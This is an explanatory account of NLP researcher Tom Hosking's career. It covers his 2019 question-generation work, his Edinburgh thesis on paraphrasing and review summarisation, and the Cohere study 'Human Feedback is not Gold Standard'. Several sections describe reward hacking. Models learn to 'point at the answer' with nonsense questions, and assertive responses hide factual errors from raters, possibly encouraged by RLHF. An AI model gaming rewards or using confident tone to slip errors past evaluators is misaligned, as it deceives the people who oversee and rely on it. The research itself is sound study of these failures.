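# Tom Hosking: research career from UCL and Edinburgh to Cohere

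## UCL and the first paper on question generation, 2017 to 2019

Tom Hosking is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field that teaches computers to read and write human language. Hosking took a master's degree at University College London (UCL) and a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh, then joined Cohere, a company that builds large language models. Hosking's Bluesky profile read "NLP @ Cohere" in November 2025. People who study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, know Hosking mainly for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). The paper, written with two co-authors, examines whether people's ratings of AI responses measure the right things. Developers train AI assistants on such ratings, so flaws in the ratings can end up in the assistants. Hosking had encountered a similar problem four years earlier, while training a neural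 network to ask questions about a paragraph.

Question generation is a kind of text-to-text generation, the task of producing one text from another, as in paraphrasing or summarising. The usual tool for this in 2018 was an encoder-decoder model, a neural network in which an encoder turns the input text into numbers and a decoder turns those numbers into an output text, one word at a time. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every word it could write next, the system picks one, and that word becomes part of the input to the next step. The numbers passed from encoder to decoder work well but are hard to interpret, and Hosking calls them "a big soup" in the lay summary of his PhD thesis, *Learning Weakly Structured Representations for Text-to-Text Generation* (2024).

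A reward is a score that a model is trained to maximize. Nobody can write a formula for "a good question", so researchers reward a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality they want. Essay length is a proxy for effort, but it stops being a good one once students learn that the teacher marks by length. The obvious way to check a proxy is human evaluation, in which people rate the system's outputs and researchers see whether the ratings rose with the score.

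### The MSc and Bloomsbury AI

In the thesis acknowledgements, Hosking names Sebastian Riedel as the supervisor of the MSc dissertation and thanks Riedel for "getting me hooked on research in the first place". The README for the project's code, *Neural Question Generation*, is headed "Tom Hosking - MSc Project" and links the code to the 2019 paper. The dates of the MSc are less certain. Hosking's UCL email address contains the number 17, which suggests but doesn't confirm a start in 2017. The University of Edinburgh's alumni list puts Hosking in the 2019 doctoral cohort, so the MSc had presumably ended by then.

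Riedel, a reader at UCL, also co-founded Bloomsbury AI, which made a virtual assistant called Cape that answered questions from the contents of websites and documents, according to Global University Venturing's *Facebook processes Bloomsbury AI addition*. Digital Catapult, which gave the start-up computing time, reports in its case study *Bloomsbury AI* that the company spun off from UCL's machine reading group in 2015. It hoped to sell to large firms, such as law firms, that had more documents than anyone could read. Facebook bought it in July 2018. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook acquires UK AI and natural language startup* (2018) put the price at $23 million to $30 million and mentioned a reported interest in fighting fake news. Facebook (2018) said only that the team would join its AI research group in London and continue working on text understanding.

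In his thesis, Hosking thanks "the rest of the Bloomsbury AI team: Max, Patrick and Guillaume". Guillaume is almost certainly Guillaume Bouchard, whom Mobile Marketing Magazine lists as a founder of the company alongside Riedel and Luis Ulloa. Max and Patrick are probably Max Bartolo and Patrick Lewis, who wrote a 2018 paper on conversational machine reading with Bouchard, Riedel and others. Hosking and Riedel cite that paper in their own work. Matching people by first name is an inference, but three matches on one paper would be quite a coincidence. If this is right, Hosking knew Bartolo from the UCL years, well before the two wrote the 2023 human-feedback study together.

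The evidence does not show that Bloomsbury AI employed Hosking. The phrase "the rest of the team" could mean the team apart from Riedel, whom Hosking had just thanked, or it could include Hosking as a member. The company's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, lists a project called "question-generation" with a description very close to the title of Hosking's MSc code, but the page does not mention Hosking. The 2019 paper lists UCL as the only affiliation for both authors. Hosking most likely did the MSc project in close contact with the company's researchers.

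### One reference question per answer

Hosking's MSc work led to *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* (Hosking and Riedel, 2019), a six-page paper at NAACL, one of the main NLP conferences. Question generation is the reverse of question answering. The model receives a passage and the location of an answer within it, and must write a question that has that answer. Given the passage "this paper investigates rewards for question generation" and the answer "question generation", it should produce something like "what is investigated in the paper?" Such questions could help automatic tutors or provide training data for question-answering systems.

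No dataset existed specifically for this task, so Hosking and Riedel, like others before them, used SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about passages of text, each with its answer marked in the passage. SQuAD has only one question for each pair of passage and answer, which is a drawback for this task. In one example from the paper, the passage is about the founders of the United Methodist Church, the answer is "john wesley and charles wesley", and the reference question is "who were two of the founders of the united methodist church?" The question "which two anglicans helped to found the church?" would have been just as good, but standard training does not reward a model for writing it.

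Standard training here means teacher forcing. At every step the model sees the correct earlier words of the reference question and has to predict the next one. Writing x for the passage and answer, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the words of the reference question, training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

which is small when the model gives each correct word a high probability. After "who were two of the", the model should predict "founders". In actual use there is no reference question, and the model has to continue from whatever it has written so far. If an early word is odd, the model finds itself in the middle of a sentence unlike any it saw in training, and one mistake leads to the next. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. On the Methodist passage the model started with "which two methodist" and ended up with "which two methodist can be traced to the church 's founders?"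 Nobody can prove that exposure bias caused that particular muddle, but it is the kind of muddle one would expect.

### Fine-tuning on a reward

One proposed cure is to let the model write whole questions of its own, score them, and train it on the scores. Hosking and Riedel first trained an encoder-decoder model in the usual way, using a design that Xingdi Yuan and colleagues had published in 2017. The design includes a mechanism for copying words straight from the passage. They then fine-tuned the model with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that belongs to a family called policy gradient methods. With their scaling of the rewards, the basic update is

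change in parameters ∝ ((R − μ) / σ) × ∇ log p(y | x)

Here y is a question that the model has just generated, R is its reward, and μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards so far. The last term, ∇ log p(y | x), is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make it more likely to generate y again. The update therefore makes a question more probable if it scores better than usual and less probable if it scores worse. For example, if rewards have averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a question that scores 0.9 gets a weight of +2, and one that scores 0.3 gets a weight of −1.

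That update reinforces whatever raises R and has no separate term for question quality, so its effect on quality depends on where R comes from. Hosking and Riedel tried three sources for R, alone and in combination, while continuing some of the ordinary training.

The first reward was for fluency, measured with a language model, a separate small network that predicts the next word of a text. The model's perplexity on a question measures how unpredictable the wording is. The reward was negative perplexity, so more predictable wording scored higher.

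The second source was a question-answering system called QANet, which took the passage and the generated question and returned an answer. The reward was the F1 score between that answer and the intended one. F1 combines precision P (the share of the returned words that are correct) with recall R (the share of the correct words that the system returned) as 2PR/(P + R). If QANet returned only "charles wesley" in the Methodist example, precision would be 1, recall would be 2/5, and F1 would be about 0.57. This is a reasonable reward because if a machine can find the right answer from the question, the question is probably about the right thing.

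Yuan and colleagues had already used both of these rewards, but without asking people whether the questions got better. For the third reward, which was new, Hosking and Riedel trained a discriminator, a modified QANet that takes a passage, question and answer and estimates the probability that the question is a real one from the dataset. The higher that probability, the higher the question generator's reward. The discriminator stayed fixed in one version and kept training alongside the generator in the other, adversarial version.

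### Higher scores, worse questions

Fine-tuning improved the scores it was meant to optimise. The table shows how each automatic score changed from before fine-tuning. BLEU measures how much wording a generated question shares with the reference question, and the last column gives the percentage of questions that the discriminator classified as real.

| Reward used in fine-tuning | Question-answering F1 | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU | Taken for real |
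|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | −3.7 | −13.4 | −1.9 | +1.5 |
| Question answering | +3.9 | +226 | −4.5 | +5.4 |
| Both of these | +2.0 | −16.3 | −2.6 | +2.9 |
| Fixed discriminator | −2.1 | −9.4 | −1.8 | +2.5 |
| Adversarial discriminator | −2.5 | −1.0 | −2.7 | +10.8 |
| All of the above | +1.3 | −6.2 | −2.4 | +10.0 |

Every model improved on every score that its training rewarded. BLEU fell for all of them, as expected, because the training was meant to make them rely less on the reference questions. But training on question answering alone also made the wording highly improbable as English (+226).

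For the human evaluation, Hosking and Riedel asked three workers to rate 300 generated questions from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) for fluency and for relevance to the passage and answer. Fine-tuning lowered both scores. The model averaged 3.34 for fluency and 3.12 for relevance before fine-tuning, and 3.05 and 2.75 after fine-tuning on the language-model and question-answering rewards together. The model that also had the adversarial discriminator averaged 2.89 and 2.82. Human-written questions averaged 4.67 and 4.72, so the model had plenty of room to improve before fine-tuning.

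A drop of about a third of a point is not huge. Hosking and Riedel call the first drop significant, but they give no confidence intervals and no measure of agreement between raters. They also report average ratings for only two fine-tuned models, both trained on mixtures of rewards, so the ratings cannot show which reward caused the drop. Still, they were testing the claim that fine-tuning on these rewards improves questions, and the ratings show no sign of improvement.

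The models trained on a single reward produced the most vivid failures. On the Methodist passage, the model trained only on the question-answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?" The passage has the word "anglicans" in brackets right after the names of the two Wesleys. "Who" presumably steers QANet towards a person, and "anglicans" towards the right spot in the text. QANet can then return the correct names, so the question earns a high reward even though no human reader could tell what it means. Hosking and Riedel concluded that the model had learned to "simply point at the location of the answer". The model trained only on the language-model reward repeated "according to the writings of the church 's founders" in a loop. Each phrase in the loop is predictable, so perplexity stays low. Combining the two rewards gave "who are the writings of the church 's founders?", which has the grammar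 of a question but makes no sense.

The discriminator was also a poor judge of questions. In the table, the model that produced "who in anglicans ?" increased its share of questions taken for real by 5.4 points, more than twice the gain of the model trained on the fixed discriminator. Hosking and Riedel concluded that the discriminator had not learned a useful difference between real and generated questions, and that training on it mostly added noise.

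The automatic scores were still somewhat informative. Across all the rated questions, the question-answering score had a correlation of 0.439 with human ratings of relevance, and the language-model score had a correlation of 0.355 with ratings of fluency. The scores therefore accounted for roughly 19% and 13% of the variation in those ratings. They were most useful for identifying very bad questions, since a high score did little to distinguish decent questions from excellent ones. Hosking and Riedel therefore suggested generating many questions and using the scores to filter or rerank them. Picking the best of a few ordinary questions is unlikely to produce "who in anglicans ?", whereas repeatedly updating a model towards a higher score can lead it to generate such questions. They also suggested using the failures as trick questions to train more robust question-answering systems.

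Hosking and Riedel tested one architecture on one dataset, with reward models that were small by the standards of a few years later. Zhu and Hauff (2021) compared a range of rewards for question generation in a common framework and found that those modelling answerability were the most effective, which seems to conflict with the 2019 result. Both findings could hold if newer reward models, built on the language model BERT, are harder to exploit than QANet was. The 2019 paper shows that a reward can look sensible, correlate with human judgement and rise steadily in training while the questions get worse, and the experiment would have looked like a success without the human ratings. It does not show that rewarding answerability must fail.

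Hosking seems to have arrived in Edinburgh in 2019 still interested in the task. A profile on the University of Edinburgh's *Cohort 2019* page gives "a particular focus on question generation". The profile is unnamed, but it lists Hosking's two supervisors, Mirella Lapata and Hao Tang.

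## The Edinburgh PhD on paraphrasing and opinion summarisation, to 2024

After the MSc with Riedel, Hosking joined the first cohort of the Centre for Doctoral Training in NLP at the University of Edinburgh. Two of the university's schools ran the four-year programme jointly, with funding from the state funder UK Research and Innovation. It began in September 2019, according to the university's *CDT NLP Student Cohorts* page, so Hosking almost certainly started that month.

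The title page of Hosking's thesis is dated 2024, but the University of Edinburgh's *Alumni* page dates the award to 14 January 2025, and the thesis entered the university's archive on 21 February 2025. His main supervisor was Mirella Lapata, a professor of computer science, and his second was Hao Tang. The examiners were Kathleen McKeown, co-author of an early paper on paraphrasing that the thesis cites, and Antonio Vergari. Some of the Edinburgh colleagues whom Hosking thanks later became his co-authors at Cohere.

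Hosking also co-wrote two side papers during the PhD. In 2020 Hosking, Bonnie Webber and three fellow students collected over 162,000 examples of questions that run over several sentences and need a single answer, and sorted such questions into five types. In 2023 Tom Sherborne, Hosking and Lapata published a method for extending semantic parsing from English to languages with little training data. Semantic parsing translates sentences into a formal language, such as one used for database queries.

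### Weak structure

Hosking objects that the "big soup" of numbers inside an encoder-decoder model makes no use of what people already know about the task. People know that a paraphrase must keep the meaning of a sentence and change the wording, but the standard model doesn't represent the two separately. The opposite approach is to design the whole representation by hand. Hosking tried this early on with Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that linguists devised for writing down what a sentence means. Two paraphrases should look nearly the same in this notation, but they came out very different and often lacked information needed to rebuild the sentence.

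The thesis therefore argues for "weak structure", which means building in the part of the structure that people understand and letting the model learn the rest from data. Hosking adds two more specific hypotheses: that discrete codes arranged in a hierarchy are a useful structure for text, and that a structure means nothing by itself, so training has to put the right information in the right place. He tested these ideas with four systems on two tasks, summarising customer reviews and paraphrasing.

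### Separator: meaning in one place, form in another

Hosking and Lapata published the first system, Separator, in *Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing* (2021). Separator rewords a question without changing its answer.

The encoder produces two vectors (lists of numbers) for each question, one for meaning and one for form. To train the model to separate the two, Hosking and Lapata gave it two inputs for every target question. If the target is "How heavy is a moose?", one input is a paraphrase, such as "What is the weight of an average moose?" The other is an unrelated question with the same grammatical pattern, such as "How much is a surgeon's income?" The model has to produce the target using only the paraphrase's meaning vector and the unrelated question's form vector.

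The split between meaning and form worked. For test questions, Hosking looked up the other question with the most similar vector. Searches with the meaning vector found a paraphrase 94.4% of the time and a question with the same pattern 5.3% of the time. With the form vector, the figures were 6.5% and 86.6%.

Separator then cuts the form vector into four pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest entry in its own codebook, a learned list of 256 vectors. This step, called vector quantisation, turns each piece into a discrete code, the number of the chosen entry, and allows about 4.3 billion combinations. When a user types in a new question, there is no second question to copy the form from, so the system has to choose a form itself. The codes reduce that choice to picking one of 256 options for each piece, which a small network can predict from the question.

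Scoring paraphrases is awkward, because a system that simply repeats its input keeps the meaning perfectly. On Paralex, a dataset of questions from WikiAnswers, copying the input got a BLEU score of 37.1 against the reference paraphrases, and Separator got 36.3. Hosking's main automatic score was therefore iBLEU, which subtracts a penalty for resembling the input:

iBLEU = 0.8 × BLEU(output, references) − 0.2 × BLEU(output, input)

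Copying now scores 0.8 × 37.1 − 0.2 × 100 = 9.7, and Separator scores 22.0. The best rival, a variational autoencoder (VAE) of similar design that does not separate meaning from form, scores 20.8.

For the human evaluation, crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a question and two rewritten versions from different systems. They chose the better version on meaning, difference from the original and fluency. The test covered 200 questions, with three ratings each. A system got +1 when a worker chose it and −1 when the worker chose the other, so an average of +36% means that it won 68% of its comparisons.

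The VAE scored +36 for meaning but −42 for difference, because it mostly left the question unchanged. Separator scored −12 for meaning and +8 for difference. It beat two earlier paraphrasing systems, DiPS (−39) and Latent BoW (−16), on meaning, and also beat both on fluency. Hosking writes that Separator introduced more variation than the other systems, but the thesis's chart appears to put DiPS well ahead at +38. The results are more fairly read as supporting his overall claim that Separator offered a better compromise. Watson and Gkatzia (2024) later repeated the study, and Hosking reports that they could reproduce its claims.

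Some of Separator's errors come from compressing a whole question into a small representation. For example, it paraphrased a question about the starter on a 1988 Ford as one about a 1992 Ford.

### Calypso: codes that refine one another

Separator's weak point was choosing the form. It picks each of the form's four codes independently, although a code may only make sense with certain others. When Hosking supplied a suitable form from another question, the iBLEU score on Paralex rose from 22.0 to 36.7, so the system could write much better paraphrases than its own choice of form usually allowed.

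Hosking, Tang and Lapata addressed this in *Hierarchical Sketch Induction for Paraphrase Generation* (2022). The paper introduced HRQ-VAE, a method that encodes a sentence as a series of discrete codes, each refining the ones before. In his thesis, Hosking uses HRQ-VAE to mean hierarchical residual quantisation and calls the paraphrasing system that uses it Calypso.

The method picks the nearest code, subtracts it, then quantises what is left. Suppose the encoder has turned a sentence into the vector (6.7, 2.8), and there are three levels with three codes each. Real vectors are much longer, but the steps are the same.

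| Level | Still to encode | Codes 1, 2 and 3 | Nearest | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6.7, 2.8) | (8, 0), (0, 8), (−8, 0) | code 1 | (−1.3, 2.8) |
| 2 | (−1.3, 2.8) | (3, 0), (0, 3), (0, −3) | code 2 | (−1.3, −0.2) |
| 3 | (−1.3, −0.2) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) | code 3 | (−0.3, −0.2) |

The sentence becomes the path 1-2-3. To decode it, the system adds the chosen vectors together: (8, 0) + (0, 3) + (−1, 0) = (7, 3), which is close to the original. If it stops after two codes, it gets (8, 3), a rougher version that is still usable. In general, if C_d(q) is the vector for code q at level d, the method chooses at each level the code that minimises

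‖ z − C₁(q₁) − … − C_{d−1}(q_{d−1}) − C_d(q) ‖²

where z is the encoder's output.

Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that the early codes carry the broad features of a sentence. Hosking encouraged that by giving deeper levels smaller vectors at the start of training, and by randomly cutting paths short, so that the decoder had to learn to write something sensible from the first code or two. Choosing a form also becomes a sequence of easier decisions, because the system predicts the first code, then the second given the first, and so on:

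p(q₁, q₂, q₃) = p(q₁) × p(q₂ | q₁) × p(q₃ | q₁, q₂)

In one example from the thesis, the input is "Two types of fat in body?" and the form comes from "How many states are in the USA?" Without any codes, Calypso produces "What are the different types of fats in the body?" With the first code, it produces "How many types of fats are there in the body?", and with all three, "How many fat are in the body?" Each step brings the sentence closer to the intended form, but the last version is ungrammatical and no longer asks what the two types are.

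Hosking traces residual quantisation to signal processing work from 1982. A group working on audio compression published SoundStream, a closely related neural version, at about the same time as his work. Hosking's contribution was to apply the technique to sentences and to find a simpler, more stable way to train the codes along with the rest of the network.

The next table compares the two systems' iBLEU scores. QQP is a set of Quora questions, and MSCOCO is a set of image captions.

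| Dataset | Separator, own choice of form | Calypso, own choice | Separator, form supplied | Calypso, form supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralex | 22.0 | 24.9 | 36.7 | 34.8 |
| QQP | 14.5 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 33.0 |
| MSCOCO | 13.9 | 19.0 | 28.6 | 26.1 |

Calypso did better than Separator on all three datasets when the model had to choose the form itself, but Separator did better on two of them when the form was supplied. On those two, the hierarchy seems to have helped by making forms easier to choose, as intended, rather than by describing them in more detail.

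Hosking also tested a flat version of Calypso, with one list of 48 codes instead of three lists of 16, and it scored 8.8 points lower on Paralex. This is weaker evidence for hierarchy than it looks, because the flat version was bound to be cruder with only 48 possible forms, compared with 4,096 possible paths through three lists of 16.

The human evaluation had the same design as before, with 300 sentences from the three datasets. By the time of the thesis, Hosking could also include Mistral 7B, a general-purpose large language model (LLM) with 7 billion parameters, compared with about 70 million for Calypso.

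| System | Meaning | Difference from input | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | +27 | −29 | +15 |
| Latent BoW | −18 | +9 | −24 |
| Separator | −25 | +24 | −9 |
| Calypso | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Mistral 7B | +19 | −2 | +18 |

Calypso kept the meaning much better than Separator, but people rated its paraphrases as less different from the originals. Given a question about defrosting lobster tails, Separator produced a question about chicken, while Calypso produced "How do you thaw frozen lobster tails?" According to Hosking, a reproduction by Arvan and Parde (2024) supported the claims about Calypso. Without special training for this test, Mistral 7B matched Calypso on difference from the originals and beat it on the other two measures.

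### Hercules: counting opinions

The third system, Hercules, applies the same hierarchy to summarising large sets of reviews. A popular hotel has hundreds of reviews, and a good summary should report what many guests thought. In *Attributable and Scalable Opinion Summarization* (2023), Hosking, Tang and Lapata treated finding these common opinions as a counting problem. Hercules encodes the meaning of each review sentence as a path through the hierarchy, so that sentences with similar opinions should share the first part of their paths. The made-up example below has six sentences and three levels, while the real system has twelve levels with twelve codes at each.

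| Review sentence | Path |
|---|---|
| Breakfast was delicious. | 3-1-4 |
| Really good breakfast. | 3-1-4 |
| Loved the pastries at breakfast. | 3-1-2 |
| Breakfast was cold. | 3-5-1 |
| Our room was tiny. | 8-2-6 |
| The staff were helpful. | 6-1-1 |

Path 3 occurs four times, 3-1 three times and 3-1-4 twice. Path 3 is the most frequent but the least informative, because it covers everything reviewers said about breakfast, including the complaint. Path 3-1 represents the shared opinion that breakfast was good. The decoder can turn that path into a sentence, and the three reviews on it serve as evidence. This makes the summary attributable, meaning that a reader can trace each statement to the input sentences that support it.

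A short path is always at least as frequent as the longer paths that start with it, so Hercules cannot just take the highest counts. For general statements, it prunes rare branches from the tree and uses the most frequent of the paths that remain. For specific statements, it uses a score that also rewards being unusual:

score = frequency in this hotel's reviews × log(number of hotels ÷ number of hotels where the path occurs)

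If guests praise breakfast at every hotel, the logarithm is zero and the method drops that path, but it keeps one about mineral pools. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of sentences, so the method can easily handle hundreds of reviews. Having too few reviews is a problem, because hardly anything repeats across only eight.

One version of Hercules writes new sentences from the chosen paths, and the other copies a typical review sentence from each path. To compare them with other systems, Hosking recruited people through the research platform Prolific. They read 50 reviews of a hotel or product and chose between two summaries. The comparison covered 20 hotels and products, with three judgements each.

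The copying version scored −16 overall, compared with −35 for SemAE, an earlier copying system, and did much better on detail (+17 against −41). Human-written summaries scored +50, and a randomly chosen review scored +1. In a separate comparison, the version that writes its own sentences came last overall at −46, behind a random review (−32), human-written summaries (+26) and Mistral 7B (+52).

The automatic scores had given the opposite result. On SummaC, which measures how strongly the source texts support a summary, the writing version of Hercules scored 95.1 on hotel reviews, while the human-written summaries scored 61.3. Hosking later found that the measure rewarded bland statements. Using "The hotel was a building" as the summary of every hotel scores 99.9, since no review contradicts it, and Hercules tended to write bland sentences such as "The rooms were clean and comfortable". The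 question-generation rewards of 2019 had the same problem, except that nobody had trained Hercules on the faulty score.

The evidence was imperfect too. In an automatic check, 85.4% of the generated sentences were supported by at least one of the review sentences attached to them, but only 27.6% were supported by at least half. Hosking considers this check too strict, but some of the grouping was plainly wrong. Hercules learned from pairs of sentences with similar words, and it put "The breakfast buffet was very good" on the same path as a sentence saying that the buffet was not very good. Such errors make the count wrong, which better writing cannot fix.

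### HIRO and the arrival of large language models

Hosking thought the codes in Hercules had to meet conflicting requirements. They had to discard detail to group similar sentences, but keep enough for the decoder to write from. The fourth system, HIRO, which Hosking, Tang and Lapata presented in *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization* (2024), separates these tasks by using the hierarchy only as an index. It assigns every review sentence to a path, retrieves groups of sentences that express popular opinions, and passes those groups to an off-the-shelf LLM, which writes the summary.

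They also changed the training so that sentences end up close together when one follows from the other, not merely when they share words. This addresses the buffet mistake. The paper reports that human judges found HIRO's summaries significantly more coherent, detailed and accurate than those of earlier systems. Readers can still trace a summary to its sources, but only as far as the LLM sticks to the sentences it receives.

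By the end of the PhD, Hosking accepted that general-purpose LLMs can outperform specialised systems, a view reflected in HIRO. Mistral 7B had beaten the specialised systems in the human evaluations. He notes in the thesis that the comparison is not entirely fair, because Mistral has about 100 times as many parameters as Separator, which trains in under a day on one consumer graphics card, and because Mistral may have seen the test data during training. The small models kept one clear advantage in the variety of their paraphrases. When each model wrote three paraphrases of the same question, the average overlap between Calypso's versions was 40 on the BLEU scale, against 77 for Mistral's, although Hosking concedes that a better prompt might narrow the gap.

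Hosking gives two reasons not to leave summarisation entirely to an LLM: its input length is limited, and it doesn't show where its statements come from. The length limit matters less now. The hotel dataset has 100 reviews per hotel at about 163 words each, and many later models can read all 16,000 or so words at once. The limit still matters for products with thousands of reviews, and so does the cost. The second reason is stronger, because a fluent summary of 100 reviews is hard to check without pointers to the evidence.

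At least one other group has built directly on the paraphrasing work. According to Hosking, Xue and colleagues (2023) kept the continuous code for meaning and the discrete code for form, but generated training pairs automatically instead of relying on human-made paraphrase pairs. Lapata's University of Edinburgh homepage lists structured and hierarchical representations among her current interests, along with a 2026 paper on hierarchical representations of long stories. This shows a continuing interest in the idea, but not that the group still uses HRQ-VAE.

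## The study of human feedback with Cohere researchers, 2023 to 2024

In the summer of 2023, when the Hercules paper came out, Hosking was also studying the people who judge AI systems. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* appeared online on 28 September 2023. The machine learning conference ICLR had accepted it by the time Hosking revised it in January 2024.

Hosking's two co-authors, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, worked at Cohere. Blunsom, who had previously worked at DeepMind, joined as chief scientist and kept a role at Oxford, according to *Announcing Cohere London*, Plushcap's summary of the company's announcement. IntuitionLabs reports that he became chief technology officer in mid-2025. Bartolo, whom Hosking probably knew from Bloomsbury AI, took a PhD at UCL under Pontus Stenetorp and Sebastian Riedel, who also supervised Hosking. By 2024, when he gave the talk *10 Slides on Human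 Feedback*, Bartolo was leading the post-training team for Command, Cohere's family of language models.

The study very likely came out of a research internship at Cohere. The paper lists Hosking at Edinburgh and doesn't mention an internship, but *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* (2024), Hosking's article about the study, includes a biography that confirms one, without dates. The code is in Cohere's GitHub account, and the team collected responses from Cohere's models on 22 June and 17 August 2023, which would fit a summer internship. According to the biography, Hosking worked at several startups and as a quantitative trader before the PhD. It doesn't name the startups, so Bloomsbury AI could be one of them.

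The study is about preference scores, which are overall human ratings of a model's response or rankings of two responses. Developers use these scores to compare models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people score a sample of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their scores, and the language model then learns to write responses with high predicted scores. This last step uses the same family of methods as Hosking's 2019 work, in which question generators learned to exploit automatic rewards. The reward in RLHF is a prediction of human opinion, so the factors that influence that opinion matter a great deal.

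### What an overall score leaves out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo first listed ten errors that any response should avoid: harmful content, bad grammar, overstepping a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring the requested format, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the prompt, and self-contradiction. A factual error is a statement that is false regardless of the prompt. Inconsistency means misreporting the prompt, for example when a summary changes a number from the article.

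They gave four models news articles to summarise, product specifications to turn into descriptions, and how-to questions to answer. The models were Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and two sizes of Command. The model outputs and human-written reference answers came to 900 responses in total. Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific saw two responses to a prompt at a time. One group rated each response from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important, and a separate group marked which of the ten errors each response contained.

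To find out how much each error mattered, the team used Lasso regression, which models the overall score as

score ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here e₁ is 1 if the raters found the first error and 0 if they didn't, and w₁ is the number of points deducted for that error. The method chooses b and the weights to minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀|. Because of the penalty, an error that explains very little gets a weight of exactly zero.

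Six of the ten error types had a nonzero weight in the regression. Refusal lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less. The other four types were so rare that the regression had very little data on them, so the result doesn't show that people don't mind harmful responses.

In the 2024 article, Hosking calls the low weight for factual errors "quite concerning". Raters may not mind false statements, but they may also fail to notice them. They agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, scoring 0.64 and 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Random mistakes in a predictor tend to pull its weight towards zero, so the regression may understate how much people dislike the falsehoods they notice.

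As an attention check, some pairs included a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated this response below its partner more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors in these responses, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and his co-authors suspect that people form a quick impression of a response and then see errors that fit it.

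Overall quality scores tracked errors more closely when people had checked for errors first than when they only rated quality. This could change how the sources ranked. People who had checked for errors scored the human-written references lowest of the five sources, by just 0.01 points, while people who only rated quality put them third. The paper's statement that the references received the lowest quality scores is therefore true only of the scores given after error checking.

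### Assertive text and missed errors

The team then tested whether a response's style affects its error labels. They focused mainly on assertiveness, or how confident and persuasive a response sounds, whether or not it is correct. They used hidden instructions to have the models respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". They used two more instructions to request simple or complex language, and included a baseline set with no style instruction. The team dropped the human-written references and added Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, for a total of 1,500 responses.

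An instruction like this might change how many mistakes a model actually makes, so the authors checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and treated their verdicts as expert judgments. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals. The last column shows the crowdworkers' figure divided by the authors'.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors | Ratio |
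|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |

Crowdworkers reported about one factual error for every five the authors found in baseline text, and about one for every eleven in assertive text. The two groups also ranked the styles in opposite orders, with crowdworkers finding the most errors in cautious text and the authors finding the fewest there. These ratios aren't quite detection rates, because crowdworkers may have flagged some true statements as false, and the paper doesn't match the two sets of verdicts response by response.

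The authors found inconsistency in 15.2% of baseline responses and 14.6% of cautious ones, so the instruction to be cautious made almost no difference to the real rate. But crowdworkers reported it in 5.0% of baseline responses and 8.5% of cautious ones. In assertive responses, crowdworkers reported less inconsistency than at baseline (2.6%), while the authors found more (19.3%).

Some of the crowdworkers' poor performance comes from how the study was run. They earned 60p for checking a pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, or less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both responses and look up the facts. The team also seems to have combined about four verdicts per response by taking the most common one, so an error that only one person spotted would not have been counted. But pay and the method of combining verdicts were the same for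 every style, so they can't easily explain the difference between styles.

The expert figures are the weaker half of the comparison. The authors knew what they were looking for, and they didn't report whether they could see which instruction had produced each response. They concede that their labels are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". Hosking later wrote that the authors' "vested interest in the study" had made them check carefully, though that interest could also push people towards the result they expect. The samples were also small. The percentages fit about 48 cautious, 59 baseline and 57 assertive responses, which would mean 6, 12 and 14 factual errors respectively. The difference between baseline and assertive text could easily be due to chance.

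Even so, the main finding probably holds. If the crowdworkers were equally good at spotting errors in both styles, the assertive responses would have to contain less than a third as many factual errors as the cautious ones. Hosking and his colleagues found about twice as many, so they would have to be badly wrong for the bias to vanish.

Tone alone may not have caused this, because the cautious instruction also told the model to act as if it didn't know the topic. That produced shorter responses with fewer claims to check and raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The complex-language instruction had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simple responses and 4.4% of the complex ones.

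### Does RLHF make models more assertive?

If people miss errors in assertive text and also prefer it, training on their preferences could teach a model to sound confident. Across the responses, quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo point out that the causation could run either way, since good responses may seem more assertive. The wording of the question also makes the result harder to interpret. The scale was labelled "Persuasiveness" and measured how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, but a response can be persuasive because it is correct and well argued.

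The evidence about RLHF itself is weaker. When the team plotted quality against assertiveness, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models of the same quality. Command 52B seemed the least assertive. The paper calls this "preliminary evidence" that RLHF may have increased assertiveness more than quality.

Llama 2 was the only RLHF model in the study, and it differed from Command 52B in many other ways that could affect tone. It had a quarter as many parameters and different training data. The team also used a system prompt to instruct it to be a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, while Cohere's models used an undisclosed template.

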